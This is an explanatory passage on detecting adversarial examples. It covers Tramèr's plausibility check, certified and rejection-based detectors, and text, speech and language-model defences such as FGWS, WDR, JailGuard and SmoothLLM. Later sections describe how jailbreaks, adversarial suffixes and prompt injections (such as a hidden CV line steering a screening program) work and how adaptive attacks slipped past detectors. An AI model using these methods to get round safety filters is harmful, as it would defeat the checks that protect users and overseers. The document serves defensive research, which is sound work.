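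The figures are implausible mainly because most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as if they described the worst case. Feature squeezing's 67% may be accurate for attackers who don't know about it. The check only shows that nobody should expect the same figure against an informed attacker.

The log-odds test passed the check but later failed against an adaptive attack. It probably passed because Roth and colleagues had also reported a 29% miss rate against their own noise-resistant attack. With 3.8% clean error and a 0.2% false positive rate, that gives a bound of 67%, close to Tramèr's 66%. With the 99.1% detection rate for attacks not designed to evade the detector, the bound would have been 95%, and the detector would have failed the check by a wide margin. If a paper includes a moderately successful attack on its own detector, its claims can therefore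 look plausible and still greatly overstate the detector's robustness.

The noise-plus-flipping detector is similar because its designers also attacked it themselves. The remaining claim of 7% is so close to the classifier's 5% that comparing the two gives little evidence for or against the claim.

Tramèr chose the 14 detectors partly because their papers reported figures he could convert. They are not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that about 86% of all detection papers make implausible claims.

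The comparison also becomes outdated quickly as classifiers improve. The detection rate claimed for a detector by Ma and Liu implied 68% accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, when the comparison classifier had 55%. The best ImageNet classifiers have since reached up to 72% robust accuracy, so the same claim would look plausible today. That doesn't show that the detector works, and an old claim is best compared with classifiers from its own time.

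### Would a slow classifier be surprising?

Nobody can run the classifier in the theorem on real images. For a detector built for 8/255, the classifier has to search changes of up to four brightness levels in either direction. This gives nine options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A faster search could miss the images that the detector accepts.

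One objection is that the detector implies only an impossibly slow classifier, so it may not be surprising that this classifier would beat the fast ones. Tramèr replies that lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. The theorem's classifier uses no more training data than the detector and does all its extra computation after the input arrives.

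Later work gives the objection some support. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defence that computes after seeing the input provably beats every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is generative, meaning an input can have many valid answers. In experiments on language models, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they spent more computation on reasoning. However, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning steps.

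None of this involves a search like the one in Tramèr's construction, and the image defences that Croce and colleagues tested gained no significant robustness from extra computation on each input. An implausible bound is still a good reason to doubt a detector, but it can't prove that the detector is broken.

### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof for each image that no perturbation within ε causes an error, so its figures don't depend on how good the attack was. Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a proof. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take within ε, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could then have, and continues layer by layer to the logits. The image is certified if the correct class has the highest logit throughout the possible range.

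Sheikholeslami and colleagues extended this to detection in 2021 by adding an "abstain" class to the network. An image then passes if, for every allowed perturbation, either the correct class or the abstain class beats each wrong class. Tramèr compared their detector with a certified classifier that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2020:

| Detector's ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
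|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures match closely, as expected if detection is as hard as classification at half the distance. But the theorem doesn't require practical systems to match. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every point within the limit, so a slow certified classifier that beat the fast ones would not be surprising. The match is therefore evidence about the techniques of 2020 and 2021.

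*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) later used several abstain classes and a tighter method of proof. It reported a verified error of 57.55% at 8/255, or 42.45% accuracy, but its definition of an error seems more lenient than Tramèr's. At 16/255 the verified error was 62.81%, lower than the network's 66.25% error on clean images. That can't happen under Tramèr's definition, because every clean error is also a robust error. The high clean error is also a serious drawback, and even the 8/255 version got 56.72% of clean images wrong.

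According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 now use Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A current comparison would have to use these classifiers.

### When rejecting tiny changes counts as an error

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector is not penalized for rejecting an input that has been perturbed even slightly. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT, a training method that teaches a model to have low confidence on attacked inputs so that a threshold can reject them. On MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But a change of 0.02 or less was enough to get 99.30% of the digits rejected,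 so an attacker who wanted to block legitimate inputs would have succeeded almost every time.

Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the perturbation is smaller than some fraction a of ε. With a = 0 this is Tramèr's definition, and with a = 1 it is ordinary robust risk. They also generalised the converse for two-class tasks. Suppose the detector rejects everything within b × ε of the classifier's decision boundary. It then avoids wrongly rejecting small perturbations only if the original input is more than (a + b) × ε from the boundary, and avoids accepting a wrong label only if the input is more than (1 − b) × ε away. The classifier must therefore be robust at the larger of these two distances.

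The best choice is b = (1 − a)/2, because it makes both distances equal to (1 + a)/2 × ε. With a = 0, a classifier robust at ε/2 is enough, as in Tramèr's result. With a = 0.5 it must be robust at 0.75ε, and with a = 1 the option to reject does not help. Chen and colleagues proved that no construction can improve on their bound in general. Much of the apparent advantage of detection therefore comes from not penalising rejections of slightly perturbed inputs.

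Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the converse to design a defence. Their system learns from the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, including any attacked ones, before it labels or rejects any of them. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same limit. By Tramèr's argument, the more relevant comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, where robust accuracy had already reached about 79% in 2022. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a system that learns from the test inputs, but the result gives little reason to think that rejection made the problem much easier.

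### Attacks without a true distance

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some attacks have no such measure. For example, an adversarial patch is a block of pixels that the attacker can change freely, and researchers usually measure it by its area. Suppose someone puts a 3 × 3 patch in one corner of a 32 × 32 image and another in the opposite corner. Each change has a size of 9, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole image, with a size of 1,024. That is far more than the sum of the two changes, so the triangle inequality doesn't hold and the proof fails.

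A version of the argument also works if one counts successive changes instead of measuring distance. Palumbo and colleagues describe attacks this way, as sets of allowed changes that an attacker can apply once, twice or more. A detector that withstands any two patches would yield a slow classifier that withstands any one. The classifier would search for an accepted image that differs from the input by a single patch, and that image would differ from the original by at most two patches. But this argument can't be used to check a detector that claims to withstand only one patch.

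The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who may submit any input at all. Gluch and colleagues study that setting, with limits on both sides' computing power, and note that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply there.

### Checking the attack as well

A detector can pass the plausibility check and still be broken, so a reader also needs some evidence that the attack in the paper was strong enough. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests this by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them.

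For each test image, the researchers replace the model's last layer with one trained to separate slightly changed versions of the image from versions exactly at the limit ε. The versions at the limit get a different label from the original, so they are adversarial examples by design. When testing a detector, they use only versions that the detector accepts. They then run the paper's own attack on the modified model. To pass the test, the attack must find an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

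A weak attack might still pass if the detector rejects almost nothing in this artificial task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one of the two tests.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed, including the original evaluation of the log-odds test. Another failed evaluation was for a detector by Yang and colleagues that no one had yet broken. The attack in the detector's paper targeted only the classifier, so it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that took the detector into account. It scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

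## Applying the comparison to text, speech and language models

Most research on adversarial examples uses images. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) say this is because people can easily see whether two pictures look alike, and because image classifiers have a simpler structure than models for data such as audio. Text is harder to change slightly. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but the smallest possible edit to a text replaces a whole character or word, which a reader may notice and which may change the meaning. A defender who wants an altered copy of a text has the same problem, since they can't add faint noise to it. Morimoto and colleagues point out that developers have to tailor such alterations to each type of input.

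A text classifier returns a probability for every class, as an image classifier does, so the scores used for images also work for text classifiers. But a speech recogniser returns a transcript and a language model returns a reply, and there is no standard way to subtract one text from another.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

A typical text classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attackers often replace words with synonyms until the label changes. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new words tend to be rarer than the ones they replace. In one attack on IMDb film reviews, a typical replaced word occurred about 990 times in the training text. Its substitute occurred about 150 times, even excluding substitutes that never occurred there.

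Their detector, FGWS, uses this difference to make its altered copy:

1. Find every word in the input that is rarer in the training text than a set limit.
2. List words of similar meaning, using a thesaurus-like database and a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together.
3. Replace the rare word with the most common word on the list, if that one is more common.
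4. Run the model on both versions and reject the input if the confidence in its original label falls by more than a threshold γ.

With X for the input, X′ for the copy and y for the label of X, the last rule is

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

With two classes, this fall in confidence is half the L1 score used in feature squeezing, except that a rise never triggers an alarm. Making the copy also works like rounding pixel values, because it turns many different inputs into the same text.

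In one example, the model gave "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" a 99.9% probability of being positive. An attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which a human reader would probably notice. The model labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.1%, a drop of 56 percentage points that is easy to detect.

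Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. The table gives detection rates for attacks on RoBERTa, a language model that they trained to classify reviews. SST-2 consists of single sentences from reviews.

| How the attack chooses its changes | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 92.0% | 74.7% |
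| Evolutionary search | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Words and synonyms ranked by their effect | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| False positive rate | 9.3% | 11.4% |

The second attack was used to tune the frequency limit, which may partly explain its higher detection rates. The lower rates on SST-2 are consistent with the word counts. For the last attack, the typical replaced word in SST-2 occurred about 120 times and its substitute about 55 times, a much smaller gap than in IMDb.

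An attacker could therefore try using only substitutes as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer words to choose from. Mozes and colleagues left open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, don't rely on word frequency. They replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record the lead of the original label's logit over the highest other logit:

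WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y − max over other classes z of f(x without xᵢ)_z

WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. A negative value means the label changes when the word is removed. One example is a scathing review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the model label the review positive.

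| Word removed | Lead in the original review | Lead in the attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The original review has plenty of other evidence that the writer hated the film, so it is still classified as negative without "worst". The attacked review is classified as positive only because of the two substituted words, and removing either one restores the original label.

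The detector sorts the values for all the words and passes the list to a small trained classifier. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 ordinary and 1,500 attacked IMDb reviews, then tested it on other attacks, models and datasets without retraining. The attacked reviews in the training set all came from one attack on one model. WDR had a better F1 score than FGWS in 22 of 28 comparisons. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that were actually attacked. The difference was greatest for an attack called BAE, which uses a language model to choose words that fit the sentence. On IMDb, WDR caught 96% of BAE's examples and FGWS caught 50%.

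WDR did worst on a dataset of short reviews. A short review may contain only one word that shows the writer's opinion, so removing that word can change the predicted label even if nobody has tampered with the text.

The false positive rate is also high. At the default setting, the detector caught 95.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary reviews. A stricter setting caught 98.4% but flagged 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues describe this as a small drawback, because average precision fell by only one point on a test set in which half the reviews were attacks. In a million inputs containing 100 attacks, the stricter setting would catch about three more attacks and add about 72,000 false alarms.

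FGWS runs the model twice per text, while WDR runs it once for each word and once for the full text, so WDR needs 301 runs for a 300-word review. Mosca and colleagues left the study of attackers who know about the detector to future work.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as a sentence nobody said. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that cuts the recording short, usually at the halfway point, rather than adding noise or blurring it. The detector transcribes that part alone and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript.

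The score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference text

The full transcript of one unaltered recording was "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Transcribing only the first half gave "then good bye said the raps", which differs from the first six words of the full transcript in one word, or 17%. The full transcript of an attacked recording was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribing only the first half gave "he goes cancer". None of these three words matches the first three of the full transcript, so the difference is 100%.

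Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way speech recognisers use context. The attacker fits the noise to the whole recording, so part of the noise doesn't necessarily produce part of the false sentence. The detector had AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.936 on two collections of short spoken sentences, but the paper gives no false positive rate. The method needs only one extra run of the recogniser on a shorter input, but it doesn't suit one-second commands such as "stop", which have no meaningful first half.

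Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detector and concluded that it was resistant, especially if it chose the cutting point at random. Tramèr and colleagues later tested that randomised version, and all of their adversarial recordings produced the intended false sentence and passed the detector. The detector hardly made the attack more difficult, since the median size of the largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels. Defences of this kind have generally fared badly against informed attackers, whatever the type of input.

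### Comparing replies to altered prompts

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT answers a written prompt with free text, and some models also accept images. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model produce something it would normally refuse to write. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model is processing, such as a line in a CV instructing a screening program to recommend the applicant. These attacks are often not slightly altered versions of an existing input, so there may be no original input and no ε. Like adversarial examples, they often stop working after small changes.

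Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, built a detector on that fragility. The figures here come from the version published in 2025. For each prompt, JailGuard works as follows:

1. Make eight altered copies. About half have a meaningless string inserted at random points, mostly in the sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words. The rest have extra punctuation or have gone through machine translation into another language and back.
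2. Get the model's reply to every copy.
3. Turn each reply into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and calculate the similarity of every pair of replies. Identical replies have a similarity of 1.
4. List each reply's similarities to all eight replies, and scale the list so that it adds up to 1.
5. Calculate the KL divergence between every two lists. Reject the prompt if any result reaches 0.02.

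The formula for KL divergence is the usual one, but it compares lists of similarities instead of the model's own probabilities. Suppose seven replies are identical and the eighth, a refusal, has a similarity of 0.4 to each of them. The highest divergence is then 0.23, more than ten times the threshold. If the eighth reply instead uses slightly different words and has a similarity of 0.9, the highest divergence is 0.002. The divergence reaches the threshold at a similarity of about 0.75.

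Eight refusals would resemble one another and produce a very low score. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule that rejects the prompt if every reply contains a typical refusal phrase.

For models that read images, the detector alters the image and leaves the accompanying text unchanged. By default, it makes copies by rotating the image, blurring it and reducing its colour levels, much like the copies used with image classifiers. The threshold is 0.025.

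### Comparing replies and voting over them

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also sends altered copies of a prompt to the model but uses the replies differently. It is designed mainly to stop jailbreaks in which the attacker adds a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. These strings are very fragile. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing 10% of the characters at random reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for some types of edit.

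SmoothLLM judges separately whether each reply is harmful, takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies on the winning side. Because it never measures how much the replies differ, it is closer to input modification than to an output-based detector. The user always gets a reply to an altered prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that changing characters makes answers to ordinary prompts worse, and proposes voting over copies designed to keep the prompt's meaning.

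A detector that reacts to a single different reply can catch more attacks than SmoothLLM's vote, but it can also reject more harmless prompts. Suppose each of eight altered copies has an independent 30% chance of breaking an attack, and a broken attack leads to a refusal. The chance that at least four copies break the attack, enough for SmoothLLM's vote, is 19%. The chance that at least one does, enough for the detector, is 94%. Now suppose each copy of a harmless prompt has a 5% chance of getting a very different reply. The detector would reject 34% of harmless prompts, while the vote would go wrong on about 0.04% of them if every very different reply were a refusal.

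Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the comparison with a vote based on refusal phrases. The detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%, and the false positive rate from 13.8% to 4.8%. The vote did especially badly on prompt injections, because a reply such as "Not spam" contains no refusal phrase whether or not the attack has worked.

### Detection rates and cost

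Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 4,000 text attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half injections, and 6,000 harmless prompts. They had first checked that every attack worked on the model, GPT-3.5. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and detection rates they published.

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mixture of copies | 86.1% | 13.8% |
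| JailGuard, punctuation only | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| JailGuard, translation only | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard, synonyms only | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| SmoothLLM, most accurate version | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| Asking a language model whether the prompt is an attack | 87.8% | 37.6% |

In a test with the model MiniGPT-4, JailGuard caught 88.3% of 400 image attacks and wrongly flagged about 21% of 600 harmless images.

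These results are probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mixture of copies using 70% of the dataset, then reported results for all of it. Both models are also old now. Using the newer GPT-4o to produce the replies raised detection rates by 2% to 13% on 100 attacks, but that test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

The false positive rates are already too high for rejecting prompts automatically. If 100 in every million prompts were attacks, the default text detector would catch 86 of them and raise about 138,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,600 would correspond to an attack.

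Checking one prompt uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. At GPT-3.5 prices, this cost about $0.01 per prompt, or $10,000 per million prompts. The check takes one to two seconds if the model processes all eight copies at once, which needed about 25% more memory on MiniGPT-4.

Making more copies doesn't solve the problem. In a smaller test, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the default detector's detection rate on text from 66% to 100%, but for most types of copy, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. JailGuard raises an alarm if any two replies differ too much. Eight replies form 28 pairs and 32 replies form 496, so a harmless prompt has many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

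Some newer work avoids comparing replies altogether. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, detects jailbreak prompts from a language model's internal representations.

### Why replies are harder to compare than labels

An ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time it processes the same image. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its replies to the same prompt can vary, especially when a question has many good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts were the main cause of JailGuard's false positives. One example was a request to suggest names for a friendly group on the messaging app Telegram. Even a question with one right answer can cause a false positive. When they asked which pole Antarctica is at, most replies used nearly the same sentence, but a few made the same point in very different words, and the divergence reached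 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

They suggest filtering out open-ended prompts before the comparison. Another option would be to run the unaltered prompt several times and measure how much the model's replies vary, but that would take more computation.

Altering a prompt can also change its meaning. If a detector deletes "not" from "Which of these mushrooms are not poisonous?", a good model should give a different answer. Substituting synonyms or translating the prompt can change the meaning more subtly, which explains the high false positive rates for these methods in the table. Adding punctuation is safer but often too weak, because many jailbreaks use long role-playing stories that still work with a few extra commas.

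Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. JailGuard averages word vectors, which ignores word order, so it treats "stop the drug and start exercise" and "start the drug and stop exercise" as identical. Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways of turning replies into vectors, and average accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. Replacing KL divergence with the mean squared difference lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2%. The formula therefore seems to matter little, but none of these versions directly checks whether two replies give the same answer.

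Finally, JailGuard can miss harmful requests that are plainly worded. A small edit can break an attack that relies on an odd string of characters or an elaborate story, but a plain question has no such trick to disrupt. If the model answers the question, it will probably answer all eight copies in much the same way, and JailGuard will accept the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the attacks JailGuard missed were of this kind, with less severe requests close to the limit of what the model refuses. One asked, on behalf of a story writer, how a character could take valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treated it as an ordinary question, and SmoothLLM also missed it.
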